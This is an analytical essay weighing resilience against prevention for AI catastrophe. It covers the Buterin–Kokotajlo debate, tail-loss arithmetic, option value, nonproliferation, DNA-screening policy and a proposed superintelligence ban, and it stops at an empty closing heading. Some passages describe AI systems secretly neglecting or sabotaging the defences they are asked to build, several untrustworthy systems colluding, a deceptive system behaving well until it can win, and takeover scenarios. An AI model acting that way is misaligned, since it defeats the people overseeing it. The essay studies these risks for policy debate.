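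In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives one AI system extraordinary powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He points out that the same scenario expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings.

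Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so this would bring the number to one or below. But he gives a range of 10 to 20 for the combined effect, and measles could still spread after a tenfold cut. The calculation is only right if each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone.

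Buterin thinks a high chance of partial failure could deter an already powerful AI system from attacking, though he does not expect people to win easily. His defence would work only if the leading system does not control physical security everywhere, cannot disable everyone's defences by hacking, and does not persuade people that they have no need to defend themselves. People would use AI systems loyal to them to resist such persuasion.

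Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that in the pessimistic ending nobody has learned how to make an AI system loyal to anyone. Society might tolerate weaker systems with bad goals, he writes, but the most powerful ones must be aligned, meaning they reliably act as people intend. In the same discussion, the researcher Abram Demski adds that AI systems would be developing the defences, so if all the best systems were working together against people, they could produce poor versions of whatever threatened their plan.

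Tom Davidson thinks people might notice this. A company could ask its AI system and a group of human experts for the 50 most promising defences, then investigate if the system missed a good idea. Kokotajlo doubts that such a gap would convince enough people. A system could visibly work on many useful defences while neglecting the few that mattered, and its supporters would have an innocent explanation for the neglect.

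Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, and supports slowing the development of superintelligence. Kokotajlo agrees that building a single dominant AI system is dangerous and that longer timelines leave more room for defence. They disagree mainly about how large the leader's advantage will be and how much time defenders will have.

Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be too big for defenders to overcome. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making a system safe would delay a company for longer than that. Davidson thinks six months "seems fine", because a takeover would take years, and so would building physical defences.

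How much a six-month lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a system six months ahead could handle tasks about three times as long as its rival could. If AI research made progress ten times faster, the same lead would mean tasks about 100,000 times as long. The 100,000 figure is only illustrative, but it shows why evidence from today's race may not settle the argument. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months, which supports Buterin's hope that others can keep up, but the scenario concerns a later period in which the leader may improve much faster.

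A close rival also helps only if people can trust it. If four leading systems each had an independent 50% chance of being trustworthy, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one was. But Demski points out that companies train their systems with similar methods and data. If all four systems shared the same flaws, the chance of having at least one trustworthy system could be as low as 50%. Lukas Finnveden also warns that several untrustworthy systems might cooperate against people.

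## Whether resilience covers only the moderate middle of AI risk

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about whether defences could stop an AI system that tries to kill everyone. Many people who doubt that defences could do this still favour resilience against lesser dangers. Their position implies that resilience is useful only against harms that are serious but recoverable, because society absorbs small harms without any special programme, and nobody can survive or reverse the worst ones.

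How much this limit matters depends on how much of the expected harm comes from moderate disasters rather than rare, enormous ones, and on whether the enormous ones develop from moderate ones.

### How much of the loss is in the tail

Researchers often model the sizes of disasters with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event is larger than *x* is

*P*(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^*α*

Here *m* is the size of the smallest event that counts, and the exponent *α* determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. If *α* is 1.2, about one event in 16 is more than ten times the minimum size, and about one in 4,000 is more than 1,000 times the minimum.

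These rare events still matter a great deal because they are so large. Events above size *x* account for a share (*m*/*x*)^(*α* − 1) of the expected loss, which is about 25% when *x* is 1,000 times the minimum size *m*.

Suppose the smallest event kills 1,000 people, so this line falls at a million deaths. Suppose also that a resilience programme removes 80% of the loss from events below the line and none of the loss above it. Since 75% of the expected loss comes from below the line, the total falls by 60%. The loss above the line then makes up about 63% of what remains.

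| Exponent | Events above the line | Their share of expected loss | Fall in total loss | Tail's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% | 40% | 83% |
| 1.2 | 1 in 4,000 | 25% | 60% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 | 3% | 77% | 14% |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 80% | 0.5% |

A planner who cares only about the average loss can almost ignore the tail if the exponent is 2, but if it is 1.1, half of the loss is beyond the programme's reach. The formula also allows events that kill more people than exist, but these make little difference, because capping deaths at eight billion only lowers the tail's share from 25% to 22% when the exponent is 1.2.

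The example favours resilience because it assumes the programme reduces small harms too. Events less than ten times the minimum size make up 94% of all events and 37% of the expected loss. If society would absorb those anyway, and the programme helped only with events between ten and 1,000 times the minimum, the expected loss would fall by 30% instead of 60%.

But society needs resilience for small harms too. A country can survive thousands of frauds, though many people will still be victims. It copes partly because it has already paid for forms of resilience such as police, insurers and banks that block suspicious payments. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they should have made clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as for potentially catastrophic ones. The claim that resilience covers only moderate risks is therefore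 weak for small harms, and the serious disagreement is about the most severe ones.

### The case for leaving out the worst

In response to a survey question about how societies could become more resilient to AI, Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, objected that the question assumed human survival. He wrote that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He expects AI systems to surpass human intelligence in roughly five years unless people change course, and thinks extinction could be more likely than not. He wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems because he thinks other measures might reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

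Taken literally, this goes too far. If the chance of extinction is 60%, resilience still helps in the other 40% of cases. But Krueger's argument is stronger as a claim about priorities. Suppose a resilience programme would save ten million lives if humanity survived. With a 60% chance of extinction, it would save four million on average. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the eight billion people alive today.

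Another answer to the survey, *Algorithms Used to Align AIs With Their Human Principals Don't Work 100%* (2026), argues that survival probably depends on countries agreeing to restrict AI that can outthink people until alignment research catches up, and that resilience would matter afterwards.

Toner similarly limits her case for adaptation, which she says does not apply to the frontier of AI capability or to the risk of an AI takeover. The frontier is whatever the most advanced models can do at the time, as opposed to a fixed level of capability, such as the skill to help a novice attack a power grid. She finds limits on access more realistic at the frontier because only the frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach.

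Toner also suspects that some people who call for nonproliferation to stop terrorists are at least as worried about takeover, but find terrorism more respectable to talk about. She thinks this makes them less credible, because they seem to be asking for permanent, invasive restrictions when they may only want to delay the spread of a capability by a year or two.

Her distinction is useful, but it does not permanently separate the two problems. If someone built a model capable of taking over, and open-weight models kept trailing the frontier by as much as they do now, many people would have a similar model within a year. Limits on frontier models would therefore have to last until people knew how to make such systems safe or defend against them.

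### Whether catastrophic misalignment is speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor treat resilience as the main approach even to catastrophic risk. They expect many of the same defences to work whatever the cause, since a well-protected power station is harder for both a terrorist and a misaligned AI system to attack. They also call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

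They call a risk speculative if it might really be zero and further research could settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course already determined whether it would hit, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. However, if an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, more observation is unlikely to settle the matter, because the outcome depends on events that have not happened yet.

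Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of misalignment might be zero because organisations usually test a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its makers would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had more power, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem, because developers can examine the inside of a system and use other AI to help detect deception.

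*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calls the distinction incoherent because forecasters can't objectively measure the risk of nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and another quarter were above 40%. Both risks could also depend decisively on unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI systems will pursue goals of their own.

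The distinction between known and speculative risks does matter when people run the risk repeatedly. Suppose a known risk carries a 5% chance of catastrophe each year, while a speculative risk has a 10% chance of being 50% a year and a 90% chance of being zero. Both give a 5% chance of catastrophe in the first year. After ten years, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is 60% for the known risk and 90% for the speculative one, because the speculative danger probably never existed.

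But this does not justify ignoring the first year. Astronomers had seven years to study the asteroid YR4 before it could hit anything. Researchers have a similar opportunity if they can study misalignment in weaker systems. But if they can learn about it only by building a system powerful enough to take over, they would have to risk a takeover to measure how likely one is.

The AI Futures Project makes the same point with Covid-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described one group of people who extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic, and another who thought this required too many unproven assumptions. Waiting for proof would have been a mistake. But *Always Account for Adaptation* takes its main example of people responding better than forecasters expected from the same weeks. The episode therefore supports taking unproven dangers seriously without assuming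 that nobody will react to them.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that organisations reliably redesign systems that fail early tests. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and published abusive posts for hours. Its owners took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it. This is evidence against relying on companies to be cautious, though Grok did not control anything vital.

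The two camps have since narrowed their disagreement. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they jointly write that alignment remains unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems must not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They also agree that AI that could do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply, would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade.

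The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether such systems will arrive that soon, and whether controls can contain them if they do. *AI 2027* argues that alignment is essential because other controls will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor expect real-world feedback to slow development, but they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

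The case for resilience as the main defence against catastrophe also depends on policies that governments have largely failed to carry out. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, describe preparations for catastrophic risks as unfinished but "on track". By May 2026, he and Kapoor were calling governments' record on resilience "underwhelming" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They blame slow legislation and poor coordination between agencies.

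### Disasters that start small

The example so far assumes that resilience does nothing about the tail. That may be wrong if enormous disasters begin as smaller ones. A pandemic starts with a few infections, and a malicious program may start on one computer. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' model, the response layer is meant to stop such growth.

The Pareto distribution can describe this growth. With an exponent of 1.2, an event that has reached any given size has a 6.3% chance of becoming at least ten times larger. Growing to at least 1,000 times the minimum size takes three such steps, so the probability is 0.063³, or about one in 4,000.

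If resilience halves the chance of each step to about 3.2%, the chance of all three falls to one in 32,000, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.5. The expected loss falls by 35% for events below the line and by 94% for events above it. In this version of the example, nearly half of the total reduction comes from the tail, even though resilience saves nobody once a disaster has become enormous.

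The result depends on how many of the worst disasters start small enough for people to stop them. The same programme removes only 47% of the tail loss if half of that loss comes from events that are enormous from the start. An attacker who released several viruses in many cities at once would skip some of the early stages, as would an AI system that behaved well until it was sure of winning. Kasirzadeh's accumulative path, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society, gives resilience many more opportunities to limit the harm.

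*My response to AI 2027* makes the most hopeful argument about tail risks. Buterin argues that people can reduce a leading AI system's ability to wipe out everyone else by making their surroundings harder to attack. He expects defenders to win eventually in software, because if everyone has good bug-finding tools, developers can use them before releasing a program. Some bugs will survive because people's intentions are complicated or because nobody cares about a minor feature, but he thinks neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive.

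Buterin calls his arguments speculative and says they become stronger the longer powerful AI takes to arrive. The evidence on timing has since moved against him. In July 2025 he wrote that the length of tasks AI could do was doubling roughly every seven months, but METR's November 2026 estimate was 3.6 months.

In Kokotajlo's discussion of the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, objects that people rarely build defences in advance. He asks why there is still no AI that can talk people out of delusions encouraged by chatbots. Kokotajlo adds that some defences are impractical to give everyone. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't put the whole population in body armour.

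Resilience might still reduce the risk of the most extreme outcomes despite these objections. But they do show that a resilience programme has to be in place before a threat begins to unfold, and that it will help more against some threats than others. Respirators, for example, could stop a fast epidemic from growing, but they would do little against an AI system that gained control without a fight.

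### How protection can make the worst case worse

A levee shows how a useful protection can make the worst disasters larger. Suppose 100 houses stand on a plain that floods every ten years, so floods hit an average of ten houses a year. A levee then stops all but one flood a century, and the average falls to one house a year. If people feel safe and build until there are 500 houses, the average rises to five, half of what it was before the levee. But the flood that gets over the levee now hits 500 houses instead of 100. With more than 1,000 houses, even the average is higher than it was before the levee.

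Resilience to AI could have a similar effect if it persuaded governments or companies to take more risk. A minister who believed hospitals and networks could cope might permit a model he would otherwise have held back. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously encouraging open model releases while staying ready to change course if AI doesn't develop as they expect. But a government that changed course could only ban future open-weight models, because it can't recall those already released.

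Wider release of AI models may help a terrorist, but it may also make it harder for a single AI system or company to dominate everyone else, so it does not worsen every tail risk. Buterin therefore thinks that hostility to open models becomes riskier if defence is possible, and Kokotajlo agrees on this point.

Restrictions can cause false confidence too, as can any single defence that people treat as complete. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider nonproliferation brittle, warn that a breakthrough making powerful models cheap to train would do more damage if a government had neglected other defences.

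Few governments have built much resilience, so the complacency that strong resilience might cause is mostly hypothetical for now. The more immediate danger is a plan that seems reassuring but can't be carried out, such as one to distribute respirators that nobody has bought.

### The climber who is certain to fall

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* (2024) that safety measures can increase the danger even if they work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Refusing is kinder, because a fall from lower down will break a few bones instead of killing her.

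Their argument about AI has four premises.

1. A safety failure will happen. They count a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase the power that AI is expected to have when it first fails.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the outcome worse.

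If all four premises are true, people should not adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask readers to decide which one to reject.

One reply is that safety could improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt this because safety depends on fallible people and equipment and requires precision, while almost any use of great power can do damage. Even if safety kept pace with the danger on average, it would sometimes fall behind, and each lapse would be worse than the one before.

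Resilience is closest to what they call mitigation, which reduces the damage from a failure. They don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing a drug against a virus, unless it encourages faster development of powerful AI. But they think it would do little against the most extreme failures, because deaths can't be reversed and other damage can be much harder to undo than to cause, just as cancelling a ripple in a pond takes far more precision than making one with a stone.

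A simple calculation shows which measures the argument threatens. Suppose the harm from a failure doubles every *d* years. A measure delays the failure by *D* years and also removes a share *s* of the harm. It leaves people better off only if

(1 − *s*) × 2^(*D*/*d*) < 1

If the harm doubles every year, a three-year delay makes the failure eight times as bad, so the measure that causes the delay has to remove more than 87.5% of the harm to be a net gain. Training that only keeps a model well behaved for longer would not meet that threshold. A stockpile of respirators does not delay the failure, so any reduction in harm is a gain, as long as the stockpile doesn't change how fast companies develop AI. Cappelen and colleagues accept a similar exception for handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber up but also let her slow her fall.

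Failure may also not be certain. In the same example, a measure that removes none of the harm is still worthwhile if it reduces the chance of failure from 100% to below 12.5%. That is a demanding target, but the danger may also stop growing. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines four ways humanity might survive AI, two of which involve a plateau in its development. If AI stopped getting more powerful, a later failure would be no worse than an earlier one.

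The most doubtful step in the argument is its focus on the first failure. The climber's fall ends her climb, but an AI failure may not stop development. Grok, for example, was back in use soon after its outburst. If development continues, refusing a safety measure means suffering the small failure and later the large one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who will certainly destroy a town and a city but might attack a village first. Saving the village makes the first attack bigger, but they agree that saving it is obviously right.

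They reply that AI is different because nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, and an early failure might prompt people to prevent them. There is some precedent for this. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that safety fears led to a backlash that severely held back nuclear power in many countries. But Grok's failure killed nobody, so it is weak evidence of how people would react to 10,000 deaths.

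Whether safety measures lead to more powerful AI depends partly on competition. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more funding. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh that supports the concern. In the model, two firms share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. They race for ever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high. A measure that made disaster less likely could therefore lead cautious firms to race.

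Rivalry can also lead people to take risks even when nothing has made them feel safer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous choices and were more likely to choose the unsafe option when behind. If companies behave the same way, withholding safety measures may do little to slow them. Sienicki and Sienicki add that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the incentives.

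One reader of *AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong objected that the main safety measure under discussion is a pause in development. A pause stops AI from becoming more powerful, so the argument does not count against it, or against any other measure that limits AI's power. The argument is therefore a reason to check whether a particular measure will speed up development, but not a reason to reject safety work in general.

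### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as how much of the expected loss comes from the tail. Aaron Clauset and colleagues found that deaths in terrorist attacks follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 1.38, which would put about 7% of the expected loss above the line in the example. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb estimated an exponent below 1 for historical pandemics. With an exponent that low, the average loss would be infinite if deaths had no upper limit, so nearly all of it would come from the tail.

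Neither study measures AI-enabled disasters, and nobody has data on enough of them to estimate an exponent. With *n* events, the standard error of the estimate is roughly *α*/√*n*, so estimating an exponent of 1.2 with a standard error of 0.15 would take about 64 events. Small incidents are more common, but they can't show whether the largest disasters follow the same pattern.

Researchers can learn more about how incidents grow by investigating how far near misses spread and what stopped them. This would help show whether resilience can keep an incident from becoming a catastrophe. Researchers can also look for false confidence by checking whether companies release riskier models, or governments relax their rules, after defences improve. Finally, they can track how much of AI research AI systems do without people, which both camps in the *AI 2027* debate treat as important evidence about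 how fast AI will advance.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. One is how bad extinction is compared with other disasters, which more accurate measurement cannot settle. In the capped example, if extinction counts as eight billion deaths, the resilience programme reduces the expected loss by 62%. If extinction counts as 1,000 times worse than that, because it also prevents all future generations, it makes up 88% of the expected loss, and the same programme reduces the total by only 8%.

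People also disagree about when a government may restrict freedom because of a danger that many citizens doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor think it should avoid restrictions that people can reasonably reject, and prefer policies that would still be useful if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They set a higher bar for measures that act before any harm has occurred, burden people who did not cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. A ban like the one Krueger wants would face this higher bar, because it would at least act before any harm has occurred.

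They do not rule out precaution, but say it needs a stronger justification. Krueger's estimate that extinction may be more likely than not would be a very strong justification if it is right. Better evidence about the danger could therefore settle part of what looks like a dispute about liberty. People would still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts, because those who fear an irrecoverable failure will require less than those who mainly fear the misuse of government power.

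## When prevention has to do what resilience cannot

A government that is unsure about a danger can hold the technology back for a while and learn more, instead of ignoring the danger or banning the technology permanently. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on which decisions the government could later reverse.

### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice in their 1974 paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, using the example of whether to develop a wild area or preserve it. A planner who preserves it this year can still develop it next year, but nobody can undo the development. Arrow and Fisher showed that if the planner will learn more in the meantime, preservation is worth more than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests. This extra value, often called option value, comes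 from being able to act on the new information. Unlike the ruin argument, this argument does not require an infinite loss.

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company publish the weights of a new model. Publication would bring 10 units of benefit in the first year and 40 units after that. There is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case people will misuse it after the first year and do 100 units of harm. Researchers will know by the end of the first year whether the model is dangerous.

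If the government allows publication now, the expected value is

10 + 40 − 0.3 × 100 = 20

That is better than a permanent ban, which is worth zero. But if the government waits a year, it loses the first 10 units and can then allow publication only if the model is safe, which is worth

0.7 × 40 = 28

Waiting is therefore the best choice, even though the model would probably do more good than harm. This result depends both on the new information and on nobody being able to recall the model.

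| Situation | Publish now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall the model, and researchers learn whether it is dangerous | 20 | 28 |
| Nobody can recall the model, and researchers learn nothing | 20 | 10 |
| The company can recall the model, and researchers learn whether it is dangerous | 38 | 28 |

Real tests are less reliable. If researchers catch only some dangerous models but never raise a false alarm, they have to catch more than 56% of them for waiting to be worthwhile. Waiting is a loss if nobody runs the tests.

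### The case for restricting access

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and small hostile states through a nonproliferation plan modelled on controls for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Sellers of advanced AI chips would need licences and would have to record who received each chip, so that inspectors could look for missing ones. The chips could also check their own location and stop working in a country where they were not allowed. AI companies would vet their staff and guard model weights against theft. Customers who wanted help with sensitive work such as virology would have to show who they were and why they needed it.

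Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect companies to keep their model weights from the best foreign spies. They think trying to would take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They worry more about weights being published than about a rival superpower stealing them, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to make a biological weapon. Once weights are public, they are "irreversibly proliferated". Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest an international agreement against publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists.

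Governments may have little time left to agree on such a line. The best AI model already outscored human experts in the 2025 virology test, and some open-weight models have probably matched that model since. Answering questions is only part of a virologist's work, but governments that want a rule against expert-level models need to define expert level before companies publish them.

Supporters of restriction conclude that defences have to be in place before a model is published. Otherwise, defenders would face the threat while still installing air filters or repairing software, so restrictions need to last at least as long as that work takes. Better defences would then make it safe to publish more capable models. But some models might still be too dangerous, because defences that stop an engineered virus might not stop a mirror bacterium.

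Governments could instead control the materials a weapon requires. This is fairly easy if only a few companies sell them. But if AI made it possible to build a catastrophic weapon with common equipment, the police might have to watch every laboratory in the world, which could be more intrusive than controlling a few AI companies.

### The case against

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. These efforts have had some success because uranium is a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. Narayanan and Kapoor expect rivals, especially states, to match the best AI models within months.

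To keep a capability restricted for longer, a government would have to control open-weight models and perhaps even access to closed models over the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restriction where they would stop, and whether they would require official approval for every new model or restrict where AI researchers may travel. Without a clear limit, they expect governments to demand more power as AI improves, and again when the next dangerous technology arrives.

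Their main precedent is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually lifted these restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. The government misjudged the technology, but nobody could have started a pandemic with encryption software. The government could also correct its mistake by lifting the restrictions, whereas it could not undo the publication of dangerous model weights.

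Some government powers are hard to remove once granted. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that terrorism after the invention of dynamite led to more surveillance by the FBI. If an emergency licensing system became permanent, or a government used it to silence critics, the restriction would itself do irreversible harm. Option value, the value of keeping future choices open, is therefore also a reason to give emergency powers an expiry date.

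Narayanan and Kapoor also repeat their warning that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, which leaves society exposed when it fails. That description is not quite fair to Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose several layers of control, but a leak could defeat most of them at once. If someone published a dangerous model that ran on ordinary computers, customer checks and chip tracking would do little to stop its use.

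The two sides are closer on short delays. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that restricted access may help in the short run. Suppose that in the earlier example a competitor is certain to publish an equally capable model after a year. If nobody prepares, waiting is worth only 10 units, compared with 20 for publishing now. But if defenders use the year to halve the possible harm, waiting is worth

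40 − 0.3 × 50 = 25

A restriction that is certain to fail can therefore still be worthwhile, provided defenders use the delay to remove more than a third of the harm.

### Whether AI needs extraordinary rules

Narayanan and Kapoor were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, whose article *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) praises their original essay and agrees that AI's economic effects so far look normal. But Thompson takes seriously the possibility that AI will learn to improve itself. He writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

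According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Thompson thinks AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. He concludes that governments need extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor object that he doesn't say what those rules would be.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that society has absorbed superhuman tools before. For years, automated programs that anyone could download have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and these programs became standard tools for defenders. They admit that the internet's early years were painful, with 15-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping sites. But those sites came back. The precedent is much less reassuring about a biological virus, because nobody can deliver a fix to every person overnight.

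Thompson's point about unforeseen abilities strongly supports testing models before release. If developers find out what a model can do only after training it, delaying release can be valuable because tests can reveal those abilities. The point gives weaker support to permanent restrictions, since tests may also show that a model is safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience requires Congress and many agencies to work together, while a president can impose some restrictions alone. They would rather repair normal policymaking than bypass it. Repairing it would help with many problems besides AI, but it may take longer than the few months between the release of a closed model and that of its open-weight equivalent.

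### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Both camps support screening synthetic DNA orders. Screening can stop an attempt to make a dangerous virus whether or not the attacker used AI, and it doesn't depend on keeping any model secret.

American guidance on screening was voluntary from 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how the government later made it a condition of research funding, until a new executive order in 2025 left its future uncertain. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, explains the details in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

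Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and report suspicious orders. The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA in the laboratory. New machines must not run any job that the screening software has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

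The largest gap is that privately funded buyers are exempt. NTI adds that a future administration could change the policy and that NIST's work depends on funding it may not get. Wang Fang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a *Science* story, reports further criticisms. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules don't cover machines already in use, and that people can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Esvelt finds some of the terms vague but expects the policy to make misuse harder.

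AI may also help people disguise dangerous sequences. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes an early response from Google DeepMind, which has shown that it can watermark AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function. A supplier could use the watermark to recognise where a design came from, but only if the developer of the design tool had added one.

Congress could close the gap for private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants lawmakers to combine it with a similar House bill and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

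Attackers could still order nucleic acids from abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep selling to American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets targets for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screen, and 90% of those succeed, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier has a 72% chance of raising an alarm. If suppliers refused such orders without reporting them, a buyer who tried five suppliers would have about an 81% chance of finding one that didn't notice. If the first alarm led to an arrest, the buyer's chance would fall to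 28%. Reporting suspicious customers therefore adds a lot to the protection from screening.

### Giving defenders a head start

In a staged release, a company gives a model to defenders before releasing it to the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This suits threats that defenders can reduce within months. But making respirators for tens of millions of workers could take longer than that head start, unless factories had already prepared.

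Narayanan and Kapoor call such efforts important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies often lack people who can use the tools. They would pay experts to attack these organisations' systems with AI and report what they find. They would also extend bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, beyond the technology companies' own products.

### Limits on the most advanced systems

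Screening and staged release would do little against an AI system that escaped human control before its developer released it. Preventing that requires limits on what developers build.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to limit each other through threats. If one country seemed close to building an AI system that could dominate the others or escape control, its rivals could sabotage the project, first by hacking and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already describes the relationship between AI superpowers.

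Rivals could delay a dangerous AI project without a treaty by threatening to sabotage it, but they would have to notice the project in time and judge it correctly. A mistaken attack on an ordinary data centre could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, clear warnings about what would provoke sabotage, and building data centres far from cities. They see the resulting standoff as a way to gain time and do not expect it to last for decades.

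In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on some AI systems. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the ban would cover systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would need approval before deploying a system to the public.

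The bill would also ban any system with a "precursor" trait that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, notes that one such trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say today's models can automate such research, so the bill may ban systems that companies already use. It would also forbid people from possessing them, but no agency could find every copy of an open-weight model.

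Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path. But the bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. According to Reason, Casar now wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower bill against AI that repeatedly builds better AI.

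Another objection is that an American pause would not bind other countries. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the pause would take effect without them. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a foreign developer might publish an equally capable model by the end of the year. If the chance of this is above about 44%, waiting is worse than publishing now, unless defenders use the year to prepare.

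The AI researcher Gary Marcus wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country. Option value supports his distinction between a temporary pause and a permanent ban. In the example, a permanent ban is worth nothing, while a pause followed by a decision is worth 28 units. Congress could repeal a ban, though, so even a law meant to be permanent is easier to reverse than the release of a superintelligent system. A pause would also need a way to produce new information, such as safety research on weaker models and clear tests for when development may resume.

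### Combining prevention and resilience

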